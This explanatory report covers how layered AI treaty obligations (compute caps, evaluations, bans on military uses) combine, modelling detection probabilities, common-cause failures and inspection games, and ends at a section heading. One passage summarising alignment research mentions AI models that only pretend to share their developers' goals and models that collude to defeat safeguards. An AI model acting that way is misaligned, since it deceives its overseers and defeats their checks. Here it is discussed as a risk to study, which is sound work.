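# Whether layered AI treaty obligations add up or fail at the weakest layer

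## The obligations and the dispute

An international AI agreement is a commitment between states about how they, and the companies on their territory, will develop or use artificial intelligence. Researchers have proposed such agreements mostly because they worry that advanced systems could escape human control, or help people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. No states have yet concluded a treaty that combines limits on computing power, tests of models and rules on use, so evidence about such a treaty comes from drafts, mathematical models and analogies with other fields.

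*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals from 2024 and 2025, most of which rely on controlling hardware. They focus on hardware because inspectors have a better chance of counting computing power, or "compute", than algorithms or electricity. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out, whereas algorithms take up almost no space and electricity has many other uses.

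*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A, a far-reaching scenario from the AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and all training takes place in audited clusters.

### An imagined agreement

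In a hypothetical example, two rival states, A and B, sign a treaty with three obligations. First, neither state may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations), a figure chosen only for illustration. Second, before releasing a model, developers must run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do something harmful, such as help to build a weapon. Third, neither state may let an AI system order a major military operation on its own, or use AI to attack the other's hospitals or power grids.

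Inspectors have to estimate computation from the number of chips, how long they ran and how hard, because they cannot observe 10²⁶ operations directly. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, serves as the unit for comparing clusters ("H100-equivalents"). If 10,000 H100s each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster does 4 × 10¹⁸ and reaches the 10²⁶ cap after about 290 days. Four times as many chips reach it in about 72 days. Data center owners therefore report how many chips they have, developers report what they ran on them, and each government passes these declarations to a joint inspectorate. The inspectorate counts chips, reads power meters and reruns samples of the declared training to check that the results match. The rival government could also do the inspecting itself. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear arsenals directly, while the International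 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections as a third party.

Checking the evaluation duty requires observing how a model performs on agreed tests and when those tests were run. The developer runs the tests and reports the results, and the inspectorate repeats some of them. The tested model must also be the one the developer later releases, which complicates the check. Baker and colleagues separate the two tasks, first confirming that a declared model was developed as declared and then testing its properties. They also note that someone with a perfect set of tests could still be unable to run them without leaking secrets, or might not know that a hidden model exists.

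The ban on uses is the hardest to verify. Military commands and companies would report their procedures to their own government, which would certify compliance to the other side, and the inspectorate would audit logs of the systems' inputs and outputs. Whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and the victims of an attack would supply the remaining evidence. Inspecting public AI products would miss most of the relevant uses, since states do not release their cyberattack tools to the public. Compute checks may not help much either because, as Baker and colleagues warn, small-scale AI is often enough for narrow military applications.

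In this treaty the cap is an obligation, and the power meter is a check on whether a party keeps it. Obligations and checks do not match one to one. A whistleblower program can serve all three obligations, while the cap alone may require chip counts, meters and a search for hidden buildings. Even a perfect check on the cap detects only breaches of the cap. A developer with better algorithms might reach a dangerous capability with a tenth of the permitted operations and still comply with the treaty. FLOP becomes a less reliable measure of danger as methods improve, a problem called proxy drift. A "route" to the unwanted result can therefore be either a breach of the agreement or a lawful way around it.

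Verification, which finds violations, is also separate from enforcement, which is the other party's response to them. The IAEA mostly verifies, and refers apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council. If B's meters showed power use that its declarations could not explain, A might ask for clarification, demand an inspection, then call for a temporary shutdown of the cluster. Sanctions or an end to A's own restraint would come after that. B's outright refusal to admit inspectors would also be informative, and the treaty could define the refusal itself as a violation.

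How well these obligations work depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the other side finds a given violation *in time to respond*. In Gan's model, installed compute keeps growing during a pause, so the later a secret program starts, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier. An inspection schedule that was quick enough at first can therefore become too slow.

### The case that obligations add up

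The idea of layering comes from safety engineering, where it is called defense in depth. A system has several protections so that it stays safe if one fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains this with the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, suggested "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" for general-purpose AI and compared them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which works perfectly alone. Its November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), described current risk management techniques as all flawed but much stronger in combination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) kept defense in depth as a core principle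 but reported that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high rate.

These passages are about AI risk management, and their examples are mostly safeguards that companies build around their own models, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Applying them to treaties is an analogy with an obvious gap. Unlike a virus, which does not seek out the households that skip masks, a state that plans to cheat will have read the treaty and can target its weakest layer.

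Still, the argument carries over better than that suggests. Suppose B trains an over-the-cap model in a declared data center and reports a smaller run. The meter might expose it, or the rerun of the training sample, or an engineer who talks. B gets away with it only if every check misses. If the checks are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely, each check A adds makes that less likely, so several mediocre checks could amount to a good one. B also has to keep its lies consistent, since the power bill has to fit the declared run, the run has to fit the declared model, and the model has to fit what the staff say in interviews.

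Different obligations can also cover each other's gaps. An efficient model that stays under the compute cap still has to pass the evaluations. If the evaluations miss some skill and B's military then uses the model against a hospital, the ban on certain uses gives A grounds to act even though the other two obligations do not. A compute cap alone would not cover either case.

Baker and colleagues give this view its most detailed technical support. They argue that states could eventually build six largely independent, mutually reinforcing layers of verification, each sufficient on its own if fully implemented. The word "eventually" matters because many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined opponent.

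The case also does not depend on catching every cheater. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, draws on years of work against money laundering and concedes that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance becomes the rational choice. Her proposed warning signs include unusual growth in compute, attempts to manipulate evaluations and rapid progress toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. A state that hid one of these signs might still show another.

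### The case that the weakest layer decides

If B owns 10,000 chips in a warehouse it never declared, it has no reason to train its model in the hall with the meters. The warehouse has no meter, and inspectors have no declared run to repeat, no model to evaluate and no logs to audit. One false declaration defeats the checks on all three obligations at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A could double the number of checks in B's declared data centers without improving its chance of finding the warehouse.

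The dispute matters in practice because the existing proposals seem to be strong in the wrong place. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into keeping monitored chips from misuse, steering new chips into monitored facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. The eight proposals put more into the monitored facilities than into the other two tasks. As the compute needed for a violation falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a small facility looks like any other building and there are too many buildings to search easily. This judgment rests on technical analysis, and nobody has tested it against a state that was actually hiding chips. If it is right, much of the layering in current drafts covers facilities that a competent cheater would avoid.

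The view comes with two further worries. One is false confidence, which is more trust in compliance than the checks justify. Every month A receives clean meter readings, passed evaluations and certified logs. It relaxes and perhaps cuts back its intelligence work, even though none of these records cover the warehouse. The other is the difficulty of bargaining. Each obligation needs definitions, inspection rights and some exposure of secrets, and each gives somebody in the capital a new reason to refuse. Arguing over the meaning of "major military operation" takes months that could have gone to chip searches, and a treaty that tries to cover everything may never get signed.

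Arms control scholarship gives some support to the bargaining worry. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can itself threaten a state's security. But this argument concerns how much inspectors learn, not the number of clauses, so it counts against an extra obligation only if checking that obligation would reveal secrets that checking the others would not.

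Baker and colleagues hold both positions, so the literature does not divide neatly into two camps. They want six layers, and they also write that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part, because a rational cheater picks the task at which detection is least likely. These claims are consistent because a layer, as they use the word, is a complete set of checks that covers every task, including the hunt for hidden clusters. A second layer therefore strengthens the weakest part along with everything else. Checks on any one route to cheating add up, and the whole agreement is only as strong as its easiest route. The imagined agreement is layered in a different sense, with three obligations and separate checks for each. That structure does not guarantee that every route is covered, and the agreement may have five checks on one route and none on another.

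Baker and colleagues also qualify the weakest-link rule, because the route that is easiest to hide may be expensive and a cheater might combine several small violations at different points. B's warehouse needs chips, power and discreet staff. An obligation in one place can therefore shrink a weakness elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if tracking kept all new chips inside monitored facilities, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. So the simplest version of the weakest-layer view, in which extra checks elsewhere are worthless, is too strong. The remaining dispute is over how often an added obligation affects the route a cheater would take, and whether that is worth the added bargaining.

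### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to keep talking. On September 24, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. After President Trump received President Xi in Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

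Neither arrangement includes any means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and says they are not arms control. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones merit a call.

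Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported his remark and quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". After the meeting, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cited a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi had called more generally for AI to stay under human control.

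VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the military understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of their content, timing or application. These accounts describe the leaders' meeting and mention no separate November session of the dialogue. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

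Compared with the imagined agreement, this is something like a use obligation, with no published text and no verification. Model testing is up for discussion but is not yet an obligation. There is no shared limit on compute. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from reaching advanced American chips through data centers abroad. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention AI chips. The US imposed these controls unilaterally, so China has not accepted any obligation by being subject to them.

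Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in December, hopes for an AI safety "pact" at the Manchester summit in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, says that the pact would need American and Chinese approval and that few people know what form it would take.

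## Probability models of combined checks

How much several checks detect together depends on whether they cover the same route to a violation or different ones. Nobody has measured detection probabilities for checks on an AI treaty, so a worked example has to use invented numbers. But the rules for combining them are elementary probability, and they show fairly precisely where the view that layers add up differs from the view that they fail at the weakest layer.

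### One route or several

Suppose B trains an over-the-cap model in a declared data center. The power meter has a 60 percent chance of exposing the run, the rerun of training samples 40 percent and interviews with staff 30 percent. The chances of a miss are therefore 40, 60 and 70 percent. If the checks are independent, all three miss with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.168, about one time in six, and the detection probability D is 83 percent. For n independent checks on one route, with detection chances d₁ to dₙ, the formula is

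D = 1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

Each new check can only catch what the others missed. Interviews alone would give A a 30 percent chance of detection. The meter and the rerun together already reach 76 percent, so adding interviews raises the chance by only 7 points.

Now suppose the same three figures belong to checks on different routes. The meter still has a 60 percent chance of exposing an oversized run in a declared data center. Repeated tests have a 40 percent chance of exposing a falsified evaluation result, and a search for hidden buildings has a 30 percent chance of finding an undeclared warehouse. Any one of these routes would give B the model it wants. If B knows the figures and cares only about staying hidden, it uses the warehouse, and the detection probability is 30 percent:

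D = min(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

The other two checks still matter, because B would move into the declared data center if A removed the meter. But improving the meter from 60 to 95 percent has no effect.

A real agreement would probably have several routes, with several checks on some of them. One rule covers all such cases. Combine the checks within each route, then take the lowest result over the routes:

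D = minᵣ [1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − dᵢᵣ)]

Here dᵢᵣ is the chance that check i detects a violation on route r, which is zero if the check does not cover that route, and ∏ means multiplying over all the checks. With a single route the rule reduces to the multiplication formula, and with one check per route it reduces to the minimum. People on both sides of the dispute could accept the rule, but they would still disagree about how many of the dᵢᵣ are zero.

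The rule also shows where an extra check is most useful. Suppose A can add one independent check with a 50 percent detection chance, starting from the three separate routes at 60, 40 and 30 percent. Adding it at the declared data center raises that route to 80 percent but leaves D at 30. Adding it at the warehouse raises that route to 65 percent, but D rises only to 40 because B switches to falsifying evaluations. A check that covered all three routes equally well would raise them to 80, 70 and 65 percent, and D would rise from 30 to 65. Whistleblower programs are the obvious candidate for such a check, but Baker and colleagues warn that they depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay, so 50 percent on every route may be too high.

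The IAEA already analyses routes to a nuclear weapon, which it calls acquisition paths. Each path is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain enough material for a weapon (8 kilograms in the case of plutonium). In one IAEA example, a state diverts declared spent fuel, reprocesses it secretly at a declared facility and turns it into metal at an undeclared location. The state has to get through every step, so if the checks at different steps are independent, its chance of evading all of them is the product of its chances of evading each one, even though the checks look at different places. A can likewise look separately for the chips, power and staff that B's warehouse needs, so the route as a whole can be well covered even if A's search for buildings is weak.

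*Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) applies a formal version of this method to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The model uses graph theory to find the technically feasible paths, then game theory to compare inspection strategies with a state's strategies for getting material. Taking a minimum over routes requires listing them first, and leaving one out can make the answer too optimistic.

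### The weak-link rule and its exceptions

Baker and colleagues reach the minimum from the other direction, by asking what an inspector would have to prove. They divide the proof into four claims:

- The declared training and use of models took place as declared.
- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- Declared data centers did no large-scale work beyond what their owners declared.
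- No large undeclared clusters exist.

If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation can have occurred. A cheater needs to make only one of them false without being detected, so the regime's detection probability is approximately that of its weakest claim.

The word "approximately" allows for expensive routes and for small violations that add up. If the warehouse costs billions and takes three years to equip, B may prefer a 40 percent risk in a declared data center that it already owns. B also has to know which route is weakest, as Baker and colleagues assume their rational cheater does. If B chose at random among routes at 60, 40 and 30 percent, its average risk would be 43 percent. A can therefore count on the minimum against a well-informed opponent with money to spend, and may do better against a poorer or less informed one.

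Baker and colleagues give an example of small violations that add up, in which a state combines some unaccounted-for computing in declared data centers with some undeclared data centers. They say that this can make detection more or less likely, depending on the detection probabilities and how they correlate. Suppose B splits its project equally between two routes. If each half is as likely to be detected as a whole violation would be, at 30 and 40 percent, the combined risk is 58 percent and B would be safer using one route. If halving the project cuts the risk on each route to 10 percent, the combined risk is 19 percent, well below the 30 percent B would face in the warehouse. If the two risks are equal and independent, splitting breaks even at about 16 percent per half.

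Small violations may well be even harder to detect. Many verification methods rely on random samples and approximate measurements, and Baker and colleagues note that these may not reliably separate a small violation from statistical noise. Thresholds add to the problem, because if the treaty exempts clusters below 1,000 chips, B can run 600 in one place and 600 in another. Baker and colleagues propose a buffer, which sets the threshold for each part of the check at, for instance, half the threshold for the whole. If B then splits a project of 1,000 chips in two, at least one piece will have 500 or more, which is large enough to count. With four possible hiding places, the threshold for each part would have to be a quarter of the whole. Each reduction brings more innocent computing under inspection, so A cannot lower the threshold indefinitely.

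The IAEA has the same problem with plutonium. It distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a weapon's worth of material at once, from protracted diversion, in which the state takes small amounts that add up over an accounting period. An interim inventory check can reveal abrupt diversion, but protracted diversion may show up only when inspectors compare the books with the stock over the whole period. An AI inspectorate would similarly need to add up unexplained chip-hours across sites and months, because each site team might dismiss its own small discrepancy as noise.

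### Shared causes of failure

The multiplication formula works only for independent checks. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 handbook, treats two failures X and Y as independent only if P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y). A common-cause failure, such as the one B's false declaration causes, violates this condition because components fail together or within a short interval.

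One of the handbook's examples is an emergency water supply with two parallel lines. Each line has its own valve, but both draw on a common intake with a third valve of the same type. If the intake valve fails, the system can fail even if both parallel valves work. In the imagined treaty, B's list of declared sites corresponds to the intake, because inspectors use it to decide where to install meters, which training runs to repeat and whom to interview.

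In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several items failed together. Two pressure sensors can both miss high pressure because solids have plugged the pipe they share, or because someone miscalibrated both. He advises looking for coupling factors in similarities between items, such as the same hardware, software, staff, procedures or location. By that standard, a power meter and a network monitor are less independent than they seem if one supplier wrote the software for both.

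A single cause could defeat all three checks on the declared data center. For example, an official might leak the inspectorate's plans to B. If the chance of such a failure is 25 percent, and the checks otherwise work independently at their usual rates, the detection probability falls from 83 percent to 0.75 × 0.832, or 62 percent. Adding checks with the same weakness could never raise it above 75 percent.

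This calculation adds the leak to the ordinary misses, which lowers the meter's own success rate from 60 to 45 percent. If the 60, 40 and 30 percent already include the leak, the checks must succeed 80, 53 and 40 percent of the time when there is no leak, and the combined figure is 71 percent. A would therefore find it hard to use a detection rate from a field trial without knowing whether the rate already included the shared failure.

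Reliability engineers usually handle the problem with the beta-factor model, which follows the second of those calculations in keeping each component's total failure rate fixed. The factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables the whole group. If each of three identical checks misses with probability Q, the chance that all three miss is roughly

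βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³

With Q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the system's failure probability is 0.01 + 0.0007, or about 1.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if the checks were fully independent. A shared cause behind one failure in ten therefore makes the system about ten times as likely to fail, and accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Making the individual checks more accurate would help only to the extent that it also reduced the shared failures.

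Rausand reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, estimates β with a checklist of about 40 questions. The answers give values of 1 to 10 percent for sensors and 0.5 to 5 percent for the logic units that process their signals. He also criticizes the model for holding the total failure rate fixed. When an engineer removes a shared cause, β falls and the modeled rate of independent failures rises to compensate, which makes no physical sense. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook, the model is reasonably accurate, though slightly pessimistic, for up to three or four redundant components. Beyond that it generally overstates the risk, because a shared cause does not always disable every component.

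Those ranges for β are a poor guide to treaty checks because a cheating state, unlike a valve, looks for ways to make checks fail together. In the nuclear case, the IAEA lists methods such as falsifying shipping records, presenting false operating data and borrowing material from another facility for the duration of an inspection. The leak in the example accounts for between 36 and 63 percent of each check's misses, which is far above anything on the checklist but may not be too pessimistic. If B can cause a shared failure whenever it likes, a 25 percent chance misrepresents it. The trick, like the hidden warehouse, is then a separate route with its own detection probability and belongs under the minimum.

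Accidental shared failures are easier to reduce. In the handbook's example, technicians service three pumps a month apart and test each one a month after its service, so they will probably find a mistake on one pump before anyone repeats it on the last. The handbook also treats repeated errors as less likely when different people do the work. An inspectorate could copy both practices by staggering its visits and using separate teams. It could also buy its instruments from more than one supplier.

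Dependence can also work in A's favor. Rausand mentions negative dependence, where the failure of one item makes the failure of another less likely. If B runs its cluster on private generators, it may defeat a check on electricity records but make the site easier to spot by its heat or fuel deliveries. The chance of detection would then be higher than the multiplication formula gives.

### Comparing checks by how they fail

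Even without numbers for the dependence between checks, one can ask whether they would fail for the same reasons. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai do this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* for techniques of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They begin by comparing one technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. The risk that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, and 10 percent if they always fail together. A beta factor of 10 percent would put that risk at about 1 percent, the same as for the single technique, although a model this crude probably overstates the risk for ten components.

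Dung and Mai then assess seven techniques under seven conditions that might make a technique fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability, a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and several models that collude. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit current practice: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. The last two are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and training on human ratings is vulnerable to all of these except collusion. Dung and Mai trace the overlap to the training process on which all three depend.

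Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, shares far fewer weaknesses with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts. In the paper's table, the only weakness that clearly affects both is that good behavior in training may generalize dangerously to new situations. Whether developers can combine the two techniques in practice is an open question.

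These are judgments by two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. Their table records whether a weakness exists but gives no probabilities, so it cannot supply numbers for the formulas. The results about alignment techniques do not apply to treaties either, because a power meter is very different from a debate between models.

The method carries over to treaty checks. A negotiator could list the ways in which B might deceive inspectors and mark the checks that each one would defeat. An undeclared warehouse would defeat every check on declared sites, so those checks would fail together, much like the three cheap alignment techniques. Whistleblowers and foreign intelligence could still detect it. Dung and Mai also argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses often deserves more investment than a more reliable one that fails along with the rest, and the same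 applies to treaty checks. If A already has a check that works 60 percent of the time, a second 60 percent check that misses the same cases adds nothing, but an independent check that works only 30 percent of the time raises detection to 72 percent.

The analogy understates the danger in one respect. A developer may be lucky and never meet the condition under which all its safeguards fail, but A should not count on the same luck if B's government can create that condition.

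### What a clean report is worth

The detection probability also determines how much A should relax when inspectors find nothing. Suppose A begins with a 5 percent suspicion that B is cheating, and leave false alarms aside for the moment. In 1,000 such situations there would be 50 violations and 950 honest parties. Checks that catch 83 percent of violations would miss about 8 of them. A would receive 958 clean reports, 8 of them wrong, so the chance that B is cheating despite a clean report is 0.9 percent. If detection is only 30 percent, 35 of 985 clean reports are wrong, or 3.6 percent. In general, with p as the initial suspicion,

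P(violation | clean report) = p(1 − D) / [p(1 − D) + (1 − p)]

This gives false confidence a size. If A thinks its checks multiply, but B can choose the weakest route, A will believe that the risk is 0.9 percent when it is 3.6. That is a fourfold error. The same clean report leads to very different conclusions under different arrangements:

| Arrangement of the 60, 40 and 30 percent checks | Detection probability | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
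|---|---|---|
| All on one route, independent | 83% | 0.9% |
| All on one route, shared failure included in the stated rates | 71% | 1.5% |
| All on one route, shared failure added to ordinary misses | 62% | 1.9% |
| One on each of three routes, violator chooses | 30% | 3.6% |
| None on the route the violator uses | 0% | 5.0% |

The gap between 0.9 and 3.6 percent is small in absolute terms, and a government might reasonably accept either. But the gap depends heavily on A's initial suspicion. If that suspicion is 30 percent, which seems more realistic between rivals, a clean report lowers it to 7 percent when the checks multiply and 23 percent when only the weakest check counts. Any starting figure is artificial, because B's willingness to cheat depends partly on how likely A is to catch it, but holding p fixed isolates the value of the report.

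Repeated reports can widen the error. If every month brought an independent 30 percent chance of catching an ongoing violation, only 1.4 percent of violations would go undetected for a year, and twelve clean reports would reduce a 5 percent suspicion to 0.07 percent. But inspectors who missed the warehouse in January because it was not on their list will miss it in December for the same reason. If no check covers it, twelve clean reports leave the suspicion at 5 percent. In the example with the leak, suppose that B's source inside the inspectorate stays in place all year. One in four violations then remains hidden, and no number of clean reports can bring the risk below 1.3 percent. A government that treats each month as independent evidence would eventually underestimate the risk by putting it below that level.

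### False alarms and the two-of-three rule

More checks also mean more false alarms against honest parties. If each of the three checks raises a false alarm in 5 percent of honest cases, and these false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. With ten such checks, it would be about 40 percent.

In the 1,000 situations, three checks on one route would flag 42 of the 50 violators and 135 of the 950 honest parties, so fewer than one alarm in four would be genuine. After several false accusations, A's government might start to ignore alarms, or B might restrict access in protest. The false alarms are harder to justify when the checks cover separate routes, because A accepts the same 14 percent false-alarm rate for a 30 percent chance of detection. Ten more checks in the declared data centers would raise the false-alarm rate to 49 percent without improving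 the chance of detecting a violation at the warehouse.

One response is for A to treat a violation as detected only if at least two of the three checks raise an alarm. This reduces false alarms from 14 percent to 0.7 percent, but it also reduces detection from 83 percent to 40 percent, which is worse than the power meter achieves alone. In the 1,000 situations, A would now catch 20 violators and accuse 7 honest parties, so about three in four accusations would be correct. But a clean result would leave a 3.1 percent chance of a violation, almost as high as when the weakest route determines the result. A 25 percent chance of a shared failure would reduce detection further, to 30 percent.

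The two-alarm rule is a bad idea when the checks cover separate routes. If B uses the warehouse, only the search for hidden buildings can find it. A would get a second alarm only if one of the other checks raised a false one, so the probability of detection would drop from 30 percent to about 3 percent. An agreement that demanded corroboration from each of its three obligations could therefore make detection much less likely, even though the requirement seems careful.

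A can use different rules for different responses. A single alarm could justify a question or a closer inspection, and A could wait for a second alarm, or for the inspection's result, before demanding that B shut down a cluster. For checks on one route, A would then keep an 83 percent chance of noticing something and reserve serious measures for cases where error is rare. This works only if the follow-up is quick enough.

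### A route that breaks no rule

All these calculations assume a violation. If B instead uses better algorithms to train a dangerous model under the cap, the meter readings are accurate, the rerun matches the declaration and the staff tell the truth. Every check correctly shows that B has complied, so every dᵢᵣ on this route is zero.

An agreement therefore has two detection probabilities, one for violations and one for the outcome it was meant to prevent. Suppose an agreement with only a compute cap catches 83 percent of oversized runs in declared data centers and 30 percent in hidden ones. Its detection probability for violations is the lower of the two, 30 percent. Once the lawful route is included, its detection probability for dangerous models is zero, and would remain zero even if A's search for hidden buildings were perfect. A clean report would lower A's suspicion of cheating but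 leave its estimate of the danger unchanged.

Baker and colleagues treat whether a rule prevents harm as a separate question from whether inspectors can verify compliance. Inspectors may be able to confirm, for example, that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations or that a model scored below a certain level on a test. Baker and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds that governments review periodically. They also doubt that a rule can hold off a given capability indefinitely, because chips become more plentiful and algorithms more efficient. They suggest that verification could instead help governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

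Here an extra obligation can cover a route that an extra check cannot. If the treaty also requires evaluations, with a 40 percent chance of exposing a falsified result, the chance of detection on the efficient-model route rises from zero to 40 percent, and the warehouse becomes the weakest route again, at 30 percent. No improvement to the meters could bring as large a gain. But the gain depends on the treaty's wording. If evaluations are required only before release, as in the imagined agreement, B could keep the efficient model for its own military without breaking the compute or evaluation rules. Only the ban on certain uses would then restrict B.

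## Game models of deterrence and monitoring costs

A detection formula assumes that B cheats and gives the probability that A will notice. But B also decides whether to cheat, knowing roughly how well A can check. A 30 percent chance of detection may be more than enough to deter B or far too little, depending on what B would gain by cheating and what it would lose if A found out. Game theorists, who call their models of this problem inspection games, have worked on it since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious studies. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the goal as an inspection scheme that ideally leads a calculating opponent to obey the rules.

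### The simplest inspection game

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) starts with ticket inspectors in Munich. A passenger can buy a ticket or travel without one and risk a fine if inspected. The two options cost the same on average when the chance of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. If a ticket cost €3 and the fine were €60, checking slightly more than one passenger in 20 would make buying a ticket cheaper on average.

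A treaty works similarly. Let B's payoff be zero if it complies, G if it cheats unnoticed and −L if A catches it. With detection probability D, cheating is a bad bet when D × L is greater than (1 − D) × G, which gives

D > G / (G + L)

If B stands to gain as much as it could lose, A needs a detection probability above 50 percent. If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold falls to 25 percent. A can therefore deter B with better checks or with harsher consequences. A check that catches 30 percent of violations would deter B in the second case but not in the first.

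False alarms complicate this if they harm both sides. If A expects B to comply, inspections can produce only false alarms, so A has a reason to skip them. Once A skips them, B has a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that B will comply if A commits to inspecting every time and credibly announces in advance how sensitive the alarms will be. An inspection schedule in the treaty text, or a joint inspectorate whose budget A cannot quietly cut, might serve as that commitment.

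### Dividing a fixed budget

Inspectors rarely have the staff to watch every route closely. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) analyzes an inspector who divides a limited budget among several sites while a potential violator chooses where to act. A violation is worth more at some sites than at others, and inspections reduce that value.

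Suppose a violation is worth 10 to B, in arbitrary units, if it uses its declared data center, 8 if it falsifies evaluations and 6 if it uses a warehouse, which it would first have to build. Each inspection team that A assigns to a route lowers B's expected gain there by 1. If A has six teams, it should put four on the data center, two on evaluations and none on the warehouse, which leaves B with an expected gain of 6 on every route. With nine teams, the best split is five, three and one, which lowers the expected gain to 5 on every route. With more than 24 teams, A could push it below zero on every route.

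So A evens out B's expected gains across B's options, which may leave the detection probabilities quite unequal. A can go for a while without inspecting the warehouse because it is a poor option for B.

Now suppose that only two teams can usefully search for warehouses, because A doesn't know where else to look. B's expected gain from using a warehouse then cannot fall below 4. Twelve teams are enough to lower B's expected gain to 4 on all three routes, and any more teams at the data center add nothing to deterrence. Deutsch and colleagues prove the general version of this result. They also find that a bigger budget can leave the inspector worse off, because more inspection at familiar sites can push the violator toward a site that inspectors have barely covered.

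The best way to divide inspection effort also depends on whether returns to effort diminish or increase. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers several inspected parties instead of several routes. If each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, the inspector should spread its effort over all the parties. If each adds more, perhaps because a small team finds almost nothing, the inspector should pick one party at random and concentrate there. Fixing limits in advance on how inspectors may divide their effort can be quite wasteful. A treaty that gave each of its three obligations an equal share of the inspection budget would impose such a limit.

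Nuclear analysts have tried to include real inspection procedures in these games. Ward and Schneider (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, simulate violations at a uranium enrichment plant, estimate how likely different inspection measures are to detect them, and use the results in a game that allocates a limited budget. Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, apply the approach to a whole state. They score each path to a weapon by its technical difficulty, time and cost, then look for the cheapest set of inspections that makes compliance the state's best choice.

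Listner and colleagues' method needs a detection probability for hidden facilities, and they call estimating it an unsolved task. The simplest of their four suggestions is to assume that a full set of measures has a 90 percent chance of detecting a hidden facility, the same as for a declared one, and that half the measures have a 45 percent chance. They concede that nobody can really validate such figures. Counting past cases would be better grounded, but there are few known violations to count. An AI inspectorate would have the same trouble with B's warehouse and even less history to draw on.

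### What deters and what states will pay

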